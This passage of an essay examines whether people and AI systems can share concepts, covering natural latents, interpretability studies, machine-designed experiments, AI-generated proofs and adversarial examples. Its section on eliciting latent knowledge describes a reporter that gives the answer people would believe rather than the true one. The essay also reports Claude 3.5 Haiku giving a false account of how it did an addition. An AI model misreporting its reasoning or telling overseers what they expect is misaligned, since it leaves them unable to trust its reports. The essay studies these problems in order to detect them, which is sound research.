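where the two ε terms are the errors in mediation and redundancy. For Carol's coin the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So if Bob thinks in terms of the coin's bias and Alice in terms of the majority side, Bob's concept almost completely determines Alice's.

But Alice cannot recover Bob's number from her majority side, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 95% of the time will almost always have the same majority. The majority side satisfies redundancy but not mediation. If Bob recorded the bias to six decimal places, it would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because no batch of 1,000 flips could reveal it that precisely. A bias recorded about as finely as a batch allows comes closer to meeting both conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to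 be an approximate natural latent for similar reasons.

The theorems also suggest why many different minds might use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information of any latent that satisfies mediation, which would suit a system with limited capacity. It also contains the most information of any latent that satisfies redundancy, which would suit a system that has to work with some inputs missing. It is reasonable to expect different minds to use natural latents for these reasons, but the theorems don't prove that they do, so researchers have to test this by measuring how similar the representations in different networks are.

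### Where the guarantee runs out

Suppose Alice describes a gas by its temperature and the exact position of one molecule. Her description still satisfies mediation, but observing a region that doesn't contain the molecule won't reveal its position. If Bob tracks only the temperature, Alice can't recover her full description from his. She could if he happened to track the same molecule too, but translation is no longer guaranteed.

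Some parts of the world have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts share a quantity that can be determined exactly from either one alone, and are otherwise unrelated. The bound on the error also depends on how an agent divides up the world. Treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observations gives a poor bound, while treating them as two batches of 500 will probably give a much better one.

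For people and machines, the hardest assumption to meet is that both make the same predictions. Suppose a diagnostic program predicts which tumours will spread better than any doctor can. The program and the doctor make different predictions, so the theorem does not cover whatever the program uses to do better. The theorem may still cover many everyday concepts, because the program and the doctor need to agree only about the two parts of the world in question. But it is least likely to cover the concepts people would most like to learn from such a program.

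The theorem also doesn't provide a practical way to translate, because a function can exist and still be hard to compute. For example, the prime factors of a large number are a function of that number, but nobody knows a quick general method of finding them with an ordinary computer. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

Their result supports the possibility of a shared concept where its assumptions hold, since someone who could compute the translation would sort cases as the other agent does. It doesn't resolve Quine's doubt about reference, because a latent for the presence of a rabbit carries the same information as a latent for the presence of a rabbit stage.

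### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to show that a machine has far more possible internal distinctions than people could ever describe. They count any set of internal states as a property, such as all the states in which the "refusal direction" is strongly active. They count any finite string of symbols as a description, including words, equations and computer code.

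Suppose first that activations can take infinitely many values. We can put all finite descriptions into one numbered list, starting with the shortest. Next, we assign a different internal state to each number. We can then construct a new property that includes state 1 only if the property in description 1 leaves it out, includes state 2 only if the property in description 2 leaves it out, and so on. A made-up example shows the start of the process:

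| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | In | Out | In |
| Description 2 | Out | Out | In |
| Description 3 | In | In | In |
| New property | Out | In | Out |

The new property differs from description 1 on state 1, from description 2 on state 2, and so on. Therefore, no description on the list matches it. This argument is a version of the mathematician Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite collections are larger than others.

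Computers store activations to a limited precision, so a real network has only a finite number of possible states. If there are *N* states, there are 2^*N* properties, and in principle we could describe any of them by listing its states, but the list can be very long. Even ten activations with two possible values each have 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ properties. There are only about 10³⁰ descriptions of up to 100 bits, so hardly any of those properties can be described that briefly.

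Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that this proves trained models have alien concepts. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary, as if someone had tossed a coin to decide whether to include each state, so they are not representations. Whether models have any representations that people can't express is still an empirical question.

The counting argument is even less relevant to the question than this suggests. A trained network has a finite number of weights, each stored to a finite precision, so its weights and program together give a finite description of every distinction it computes. None of those distinctions can therefore be among the properties that Cantor's method proves indescribable. The description is also far shorter than a list of all the possible states. If a network has an alien concept, the problem will be that people can't understand its description, which the counting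 argument doesn't address.

The same argument applies to brains. We could treat a neighbour's neural activity as a set of states, and those states would have more possible properties than we have descriptions. Yet we don't normally take this as a reason to doubt that the neighbour means rabbits by "rabbit".

Pierucci and colleagues give better reasons to take seriously the possibility that AI systems have concepts unfamiliar to humans. Most methods for studying networks start with a concept that researchers can already name and look for it in the model. Pierucci and colleagues argue that we may find so few unfamiliar concepts because we have hardly looked for them, and they compare this with Enrico Fermi's question about why we have seen no extraterrestrials. They propose a way to search for such concepts without naming them first.

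Training can reward communication that people don't understand. When AI agents learn to cooperate, a useful message only has to help the agent that receives it. In work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, agents began with human language and drifted away from it when training rewarded them only for completing a task. The internal distinctions behind the messages could change in the same way.

The alien concepts Pierucci and colleagues describe are all hypothetical. In one example, one feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "Violated expectation" roughly describes these cases, but the feature might represent something more precise. Even then, people might learn to recognise it from enough examples. It would then be unfamiliar but not alien in the strict sense.

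### The conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) offer a more hopeful conjecture in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They propose that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. Under this conjecture, a network could still have concepts that people lack, as long as people could learn the important ones with effort and good explanations.

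Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which applies only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class" that they leave for later work to define. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, given enough time and aids such as notes and software. The weak form is that people can understand most of what is important.

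The paper acknowledges that it offers no arguments for the principle. It calls the principle a precondition for its field, because researchers could hardly explain a model if they couldn't understand most of its concepts. That gives researchers a good reason to investigate the conjecture, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that some minds might similarly be able to explain any mind of the same class. But simulating a process is different from understanding it. A patient person could carry out every multiplication behind move 37 by hand and still not know why it was a good move. Edward's young chess player has every concept needed to describe a forced checkmate but still can't follow it. Perhaps notes and software could always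 make up for such limits, but nobody has shown that they could.

The weak form would be easier to test, for example by measuring how much of the variation in a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for. But a high share could be misleading. An explanation of every move AlphaGo made in the second game except move 37 would account for nearly all of its play while leaving out the move people most wanted to understand.

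### A reporter that repeats what people would believe

Even if the conjecture is true and everything important that a machine knows can be put into human terms, people would still need a way to get that knowledge out of the machine. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult. It is a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended.

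"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a model that learns to predict what cameras will show after a given series of actions. A planning program then chooses actions that lead to good-looking footage, but some actions would do this by tampering with the cameras. If the system guards a diamond, for example, a thief could take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor's internal state may track the theft, but people who see only the footage will think the diamond is safe.

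The obvious solution is to train a second network, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state, using correct answers that people supply for cases they can judge. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, a direct translator, converts what the predictor's state represents into human terms. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

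| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

People can't fix this by adding the third case to the training examples, because the footage would fool them too. They would mark "It's there" as correct, and training would penalise the direct translator for giving the true answer.

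As with Kripke's plus and quus, the answers that people can check fit both reporters, and the two disagree in the cases where people most need the answer. Asking the system whether it is honest doesn't help either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a language model that says whatever people are most likely to believe, and that answers yes when asked if it is completely honest.

If the presence of the diamond were a natural latent, and the predictor's own latents met Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, a correct translation would exist. But its existence would not ensure that training produces the direct translator. If the predictor represents the world very differently from us, translating its state could take a long computation, and imitating a person who watches a video might be much easier to learn.

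The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to rule out the human simulator. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance because they are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. When the footage leaves several possibilities open, it picks one at random and answers as if that one were true. Its answers would then vary a great deal without being more accurate.

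*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) studies this problem experimentally, looking for patterns in a model's activations that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. A simple classifier called a probe turns those patterns into something people can read. But if the probe is trained on human labels, researchers still have to show that it tracks the truth in cases where people would be wrong.

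ARC has moved away from the approaches it surveyed in 2021, according to a summary of its overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. It now hopes to explain mechanically how a network produces its behaviour and to detect when the same behaviour has a different cause. For example, footage normally shows a diamond because there is one in front of the camera, but after the theft it shows one because there is a picture there. A method that detected this change of cause could raise an alarm without translating either cause into human terms, so people could protect the diamond without sharing the predictor's concepts.

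A nearer goal, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of ARC's home page, is to understand a network's outputs better than is possible with random sampling, which involves running the network on many random inputs and observing the outputs. ARC wants to predict the outputs from the network's structure instead.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a serious difficulty with this plan. No manageable explanation can cover everything a network does, so it has to focus on what matters. But if a network had hidden aims, they might not affect its measured performance, and the explanation would have to include them while omitting countless other details that don't affect performance either. Someone who had since returned to ARC commented that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025, but didn't know whether those answers would be more comforting. In *Returning to ARC*,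 ARC's executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" and says the main task for the next six months is to build the techniques for finding such explanations.

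## Cases in which a machine's solution worked before anyone could explain it

Engineers and scientists have faced smaller versions of ARC's problem since at least the 1990s, when search programs produced designs that worked but that nobody could at first explain. These designs are easier to study than AlphaGo's move 37 because people can take apart a circuit or an experiment, change one piece and observe the effect. They have explained some of the designs with existing terms and at least one with a term they had to invent. Others remain partly unexplained.

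### Detectors explained with known physics

Physicists detect gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, with L-shaped instruments such as those of the LIGO observatory in the United States. A laser near the corner sends light down two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters how the returning beams combine.

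Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to search for better detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to optimise one by one, so they simulated a grid of these parts with adjustable settings, up to 187 of them for a three-by-three grid. A mirror set to let all the light through has no effect, so changing the settings also changes the layout. Their program, Urania, adjusted the settings to improve the simulated sensitivity and removed parts that made no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found about 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, the planned next generation of LIGO.

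Krenn and colleagues had first tuned Voyager's settings for each purpose, so the advantage had to come from the new layouts. For signals from neutron stars that have just merged, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive, so it could detect the same event about 4.1 times as far away and search a volume of space nearly 70 times as large.

The early designs had no symmetry and looked like a mess, Adhikari recalled in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. Even after tidying them up, the team took months to understand why one design added a three-kilometre ring between the main instrument and the light detector. The physicists concluded that the ring probably used an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

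Most of the designs that Krenn and colleagues examined shared a different trick, which they could explain completely. A separate laser feeds each arm, and the light from both arms meets at a beam splitter in the corner and leaves through two outputs. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the plain laser light has opposite signs in the two outputs, while the signal from the gravitational wave has the same sign in both. Suppose, to simplify, that the outputs carry +1 and −1 units of laser light and that each carries 0.001 units of signal. If a mirror closes one output and sends its light to the other, the laser light cancels and the signal doubles to 0.002. One design that uses this trick needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser.

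This is a shared rationale in the full sense, since a physicist who follows it can use the trick in another instrument. But the physicists don't necessarily share a concept with Urania. The program kept whatever settings scored better, and nothing suggests that it represented the idea of cancelling the laser light. The results also come from simulations that use standard optics, so there was good reason to expect an explanation in standard terms.

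### A network that adds by turning

With a neural network, researchers can compare a proposed explanation with the numbers inside the network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more. Clock arithmetic works the same way: four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The network saw only 30% of the possible sums in training. It soon memorised these, but did poorly on the other sums for a long time before it began to get them right as well. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking", and it was unclear what the network had learned in the meantime.

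Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to represent numbers as positions on five circles. On one of them, adding 1 means moving 14/113 of the way around. For example, 60 + 75 is 135, or 22 after subtracting 113. On this circle, 60 is 840/113 of a turn, or seven full turns and 49/113 of another, and 75 is nine full turns and 33/113. Ignoring the full turns, these add up to 82/113 of a turn. The number 22 is two full turns and 82/113, so it lies at the same position. The network never has to subtract 113, because full turns don't change a position on a circle.

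The network does the adding with sines and cosines, using an identity from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. A perfect match scores 1. One circle isn't enough, because on the circle just described, the number 30 lies only about 3° from 22. The other circles, whose steps are 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts of 113, separate the two:

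| Possible answer | Step 14 | Step 35 | Step 41 | Step 42 | Step 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 23 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 30 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The table simplifies by giving the five circles equal weight. Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by removing parts of the calculation. The network could no longer add when they removed the patterns for these five circles, but removing the other patterns did not make it worse at adding.

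Mathematicians have long described this kind of addition as rotation, so the explanation needed no new concept. Anyone who follows it can apply it to a clock with 12 hours. But some networks that add correctly work differently, which no one could tell from their answers alone. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that did the same task by averaging the two positions on a circle instead of adding the two turns.

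### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A large language model also learns to add without anyone programming a method into it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two calculations running in parallel. One used the rough sizes of the numbers to put the answer near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. If the rough estimate allows anything from 88 to 97, then 95 is the only number that fits both.

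When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it gave the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. That explanation shows why 95 is correct, and a pupil could use it to do the next sum, but it was a false description of what the network had done. The model had probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and had learned to add by whatever internal method produced correct sums. Like ARC's human simulator, it gave the account a person would expect.

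People can therefore learn a rationale from a machine's explanation without learning anything about the machine. In arithmetic this is harmless, since the school method works, but it would matter more if someone used the explanation to predict the machine's errors. A person using the school method might forget to carry and answer 85, whereas a system that combines a rough estimate with a last digit would be more likely to err when the estimate is off.

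Researchers do not yet have a single account of how language models add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three other models place numbers along a helix and add partly by rotation, as the small network did. Different models may use different methods, or the two studies may describe different aspects of a similar method.

### An experiment that needed a new term

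Before Krenn turned to gravitational waves, his program MELVIN searched for ways to entangle photons, or put particles of light into a single shared quantum state. Scientific American reports that he and his colleagues could take days or weeks to understand one of its designs. In one case they found a principle that they could generalise as soon as they understood it. Other teams later performed experiments that MELVIN had identified.

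The physicists named the principle "entanglement by path identity". Either of two crystals could have produced a pair of photons, and the experimenters align the photons' paths so that nothing can reveal which crystal did. The two possibilities then combine into an entangled state. A physicist could learn the new term from a few sentences about crystals, photons and paths. Hewitt and colleagues hope new words for machine concepts will work the same way, although this term describes the experiment's design rather than anything inside MELVIN.

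The format of a solution also affects how long people take to understand it. According to Scientific American, the physicists could understand the designs of THESEUS, a successor program, almost immediately. PyTheus, a related program, represents an experiment as a graph (points joined by lines) and adjusts the graph until it should produce the desired quantum state.

A machine's design can surprise experts even when its format is readable. Physicists had known since 1993 how to entangle two photons that had never interacted, using a scheme from Anton Zeilinger's group. When Krenn's student Soren Arlt asked the software for the best way to do it, the design looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was sure it was wrong. The design was simpler and borrowed from multiphoton interference, a separate area of research. Quanta Magazine reports that Krenn's team confirmed it by mathematical analysis,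 and that in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University announced that they had built it and that it worked. This is stronger evidence than the detector designs because the machine's solution has been tested outside a simulation.

### The evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the oldest of these cases, in which a program modelled on natural selection designed a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The chip was made of identical cells, and 1,800 bits of memory determined what each of 100 cells did and which neighbours it took signals from. Many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted in under five billionths of a second, while the slower tone repeated only once every thousandth of a second.

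The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played the tones and measured how much the average output voltage differed between them. It produced the next generation from the strings that scored best, with a few random changes. Earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed, probably because small improvements didn't raise the score. This time the output looked perfect after about 4,100 generations, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

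Thompson then froze cells at constant values and found that only 32 mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. Heating or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies at which the output changed. When he moved the design to another area of the same chip, the best version lost about 7% of its score, but 100 more generations of selection restored perfect performance. The program had tested its designs on a real chip, so they could use physical details that engineers normally try to keep from affecting a circuit.

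Thompson and a colleague later explained a good deal of it. Each tone consists of pulses, which last 0.5 milliseconds for the lower tone and 0.05 milliseconds for the higher one. The circuit settled into a fixed state almost as soon as a pulse began and stayed there until it ended. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, the output was correct for its length. They monitored internal signals and power use, and built a detector for very brief spikes, but found no activity during the pulse that could have measured its length.

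The engineers got a clue from the circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency. Its output oscillated at one rate after a long pulse and at another after a short one. In the final circuit, one part produced a similar difference and the rest turned it into a steady output. The unconnected cells lay beside the wires that carried these signals and affected their timing. The engineers could reproduce that later stage in simulation, but they never found out what stored the length of the pulse. They guessed that electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere on the chip.

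Their partial explanation was still useful because it showed that the circuit returned to the same state with every pulse, so it was very unlikely to develop a fault after running normally for months. The part they could not explain seems to be an unmeasured physical effect rather than an idea that people lack. If someone found a stray charge in the right place, an ordinary electronics textbook would cover it. The circuit is therefore a poor example of an alien concept, but it shows that people may be unable to explain a machine completely even when its task is simple and they have full access to it.

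### Shapes and formulas that lack a reason

More recently, researchers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras designed parts for wireless chips, including antennas, filters and devices that split a signal. Sullivan (2025) announced the work for Princeton in *AI slashes cost and time for chip design*. An engineer normally starts from a standard shape and adjusts it. In related work on antennas, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta instead divide a surface into small patches so that nearly any shape is possible (*Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*). Even a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each either metal or empty, allows about 10⁷⁷ patterns.

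For the chips, a neural network learned to predict how a pattern would transmit or radiate a signal, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered the patterns and kept the better ones. The group manufactured a handful of the designs and they worked, but the researchers couldn't readily explain how. In principle they can calculate the currents in every patch from the known laws of electromagnetism, but they lack the kind of summary an engineer would use, such as which part blocks one frequency and what to change to block another. Such a summary may not exist if the chip's behavior depends on the whole shape.

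Scientists can also lack an explanation for something as simple as a formula. Quanta Magazine reports that the physicist Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of a clump of dark matter from the properties of nearby clumps. It fits the data better than a formula made by people, but Cranmer said that it lacked "the story about how you get there". Anyone can read the formula and apply it to a new clump without translation, but nobody could yet say why the densities should follow it.

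### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians now face this problem on a much larger scale. A proof can convince them that a theorem is true without showing them why, and they increasingly receive AI-generated proofs in which a computer has verified every step.

That verdict often comes from Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program checks that each step follows from the definitions and axioms by a permitted rule. Authors can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and anyone can search for it. In August 2026, OpenAI released proofs for ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, and Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry". According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

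A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the formal definitions, but someone still has to make sure that the statement and definitions match what mathematicians mean. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the definition of "prime" mistakenly included every odd number, the proof would take one line, because any even number *n* is 1 plus the odd number *n* − 1. Lean would accept the proof, but the conjecture would still be open. A checker provides the kind of test that the theory of goal-oriented communication requires, but only after people have established shared reference for the words in the statement.

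OpenAI published far more results on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to company figures reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis among OpenAI's claims. The hypothesis implies that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2, and OpenAI claims to have proved that it has none with real part greater than 7/8.

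Far fewer of the results have been independently confirmed. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 of them have formal versions. According to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and that it revised 14 others. An independent advisory group of mathematicians said that the release includes solutions to hundreds of open questions, but the group has not endorsed them.

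Mathematicians have disagreed about what the release is worth. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a person with the zeta result would instantly win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He was praising the result, but others have complained about the explanations. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the author describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Tom's Hardware reports that other researchers found nonsensical explanations and results that somebody had already proved.

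Some critics fear that mathematicians will be unable to build on results if they can't see how anyone would arrive at them. The Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI and return to scholarship centred on human understanding. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, shared the association's statement. OpenAI says it will fund workshops on understanding major AI-produced results.

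These reactions came within days, and even a major human proof may take mathematicians months or years to review. An unreadable manuscript may also just be badly written. So for now many of the proofs are unexplained only because few people have had time to study them. The manuscripts and Lean files express the arguments in mathematical language, so untranslatable concepts are probably not the source of the difficulty. A mathematician could still check every line and miss the point, like Edward's young chess player. The test of understanding will be whether mathematicians can use an idea from one of these proofs on another problem.

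### What the famous cases leave out

We can't infer from these examples how often machines find solutions that people are unable to explain, because people retell stories of baffling designs that worked and usually discard the ones that failed. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say in its August announcement how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI gave that figure, about 4,000, in its October release. But we can't divide 372 by 4,000 to get a success rate, since a family may contain several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant.

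Machines also find many solutions that people can readily explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that several evolutionary algorithms produced designs that other inventors had already patented, while some evolved oscillator circuits remained hard to explain even after analysis. People can also mistake an existing solution for a new one. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes an OpenAI manager's announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature.

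The successful explanations are a biased sample too. Nanda and colleagues chose a very small network and a task with a tidy mathematical structure, which gave them an unusually good chance of success. Krenn and colleagues analysed several of their best designs, not all 50. A fairer estimate would need a random sample of working solutions. Experts would have the same amount of time to explain each one and would then try to apply the explanation to a new case. OpenAI's 372 families of results would be a good source for such a sample, once mathematicians know which of the proofs are correct.

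## Experiments in which machines rely on signals people do not notice

In controlled experiments, researchers decide in advance which signals a machine will receive, then test what it has learned from them. Several such experiments have found machines relying on signals that people overlook. Work on Go has found the reverse, a shape that amateurs understand but very strong programs misjudge.

### Pictures with the wrong labels

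An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have known for more than a decade that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer with great confidence. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations change patterns that help to predict the category, whereas many researchers had attributed adversarial examples to a defect in the network.

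Their argument depends on two definitions. Suppose there are two categories, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a feature *f* gives each picture *x* a score. The feature is useful if its score tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst alteration δ that the rules permit:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

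For example, the shape of the ears might have a usefulness of 0.8 and a faint texture a usefulness of 0.5. If an invisible change to the picture can lower the usefulness of the ears by only 0.1 but that of the texture by 0.9, the ears still score 0.7 in the worst case, while the texture scores −0.4 and points to the wrong category. Training a classifier only for accuracy on ordinary pictures does not discourage it from using the texture.

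To find out whether such fragile features are enough by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person:

1. They took a picture, such as a cat, from a standard collection.
2. They chose a target category, such as "deer".
3. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier called the picture a deer.
4. They labelled it "deer" and added it to the new set.

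They trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. They chose each target at random in one version and based it on the true category in the other, so that every cat might be labelled "deer".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten categories) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
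| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target fixed by true category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result in the last row is in some ways the most impressive, because a network that had learned from ears and whiskers in that training set would call every cat in the test a deer and score below 10%. To reach 43.7%, the network must have relied heavily on the invisible patterns, even though the visible ones also predicted the training labels.

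In a closely related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of a different design and got the same results, which suggests that the invisible patterns are not just a trace of the first classifier's own weights. With random targets, a little visible information can leak into the labels. The version with fixed targets avoids this problem because its visible features lead to wrong answers.

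A person and the network trained on random targets would therefore agree about most ordinary pictures, although the network had learned almost nothing from the features the person uses. They share reference on those pictures, but they don't share a concept, because an alteration the person can't see is enough to make them disagree. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that while a classifier relies on features people can't perceive, people can't expect an explanation of it to be both meaningful to them and faithful to the classifier. If they are right, people can't share a rationale with these networks either, at least until they find some way to perceive the features or understand where they come from.

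### Features, artefacts and bugs

Other researchers replicated and extended the experiments within months, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Several disagreed about what the experiments showed. Eric Wallace pointed out that the first classifier had learned from correct labels, so its knowledge could pass to the second through the altered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only the fragile features could have carried the knowledge. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier instead of patterns in the data. A new network trained on these examples can't learn to classify ordinary pictures.

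The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that the invisible patterns might be artefacts, meaning regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and what it measures, rather than real features of the world or random noise. For example, when a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch, although the horn doesn't change. Listeners who didn't know the cause would draw a false conclusion about the horn, but once they knew it, they could use the drop to work out the train's speed. Buckner therefore thought we should find out where a pattern comes from before deciding whether to rely on it.

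He also took seriously the possibility that some of the patterns are real but people can't perceive them. Many birds, for example, have four kinds of colour receptor and see contrasts in each other's plumage that most people don't. Quine, who expected science to outgrow our innate sense of similarity, might have welcomed features that a machine found first. But a theory stated in terms of such features might predict well and still leave people feeling that they had understood nothing.

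One of Buckner's proposed tests was to check whether several methods detect the same pattern, because a pattern that only one method detects is more likely to be an artefact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks on pictures that contained only the visible features or only the invisible ones. Besides training with labels, they used three methods that need none: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on visible features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieved on natural pictures. With invisible features, the figure fell to 31% for the worst method.

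This is good evidence that the invisible features are less generally useful than visible ones, but it doesn't show that the invisible features are all artefacts. Li and colleagues had extracted them from networks trained with labels, and a network trained another way may rely on invisible patterns of its own. A pattern can also be real but useful for only one purpose.

More recent work suggests that both sides were partly right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures and confirmed that networks could learn from them. They then trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points. If an alteration that fooled the original also changed the copies' answers, it had probably changed a pattern in the data. If it fooled only the original, it had probably exploited a flaw in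 that one classifier.

When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of those designed to fool only one network went back to the correct label. Very weak alterations often exploited blind spots, while stronger ones mostly changed patterns that all the copies used. Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

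People may have something to gain by learning an invisible pattern if it is real rather than an artefact. The distinction matters less to whether people and the classifier share a concept today, because either way the classifier sorts pictures by something people don't perceive. But separately trained networks often pick up the same patterns, so they can agree with each other about a picture on a basis that people don't share.

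### A naming game that works on noise

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) had already shown two networks agreeing with each other in this way. The networks, a Sender and a Receiver, play a game. The Sender gets two pictures of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and is told which one is the target. It then sends one of 100 arbitrary symbols. The Receiver gets the pictures in random order and has to pick the target. Training rewards both networks when the Receiver is right.

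Bouchacourt and Baroni tested whether the networks had invented words for "beaver" and "bayonet" by replacing the pictures with random numbers. The networks never received raw pixels, only a list of 4,096 numbers that another trained network had computed from each picture, so random lists could replace the real ones. The researchers also tried a harder game, in which the Receiver saw a different beaver and a different bayonet from the Sender's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

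| Trained on | Tested on the same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
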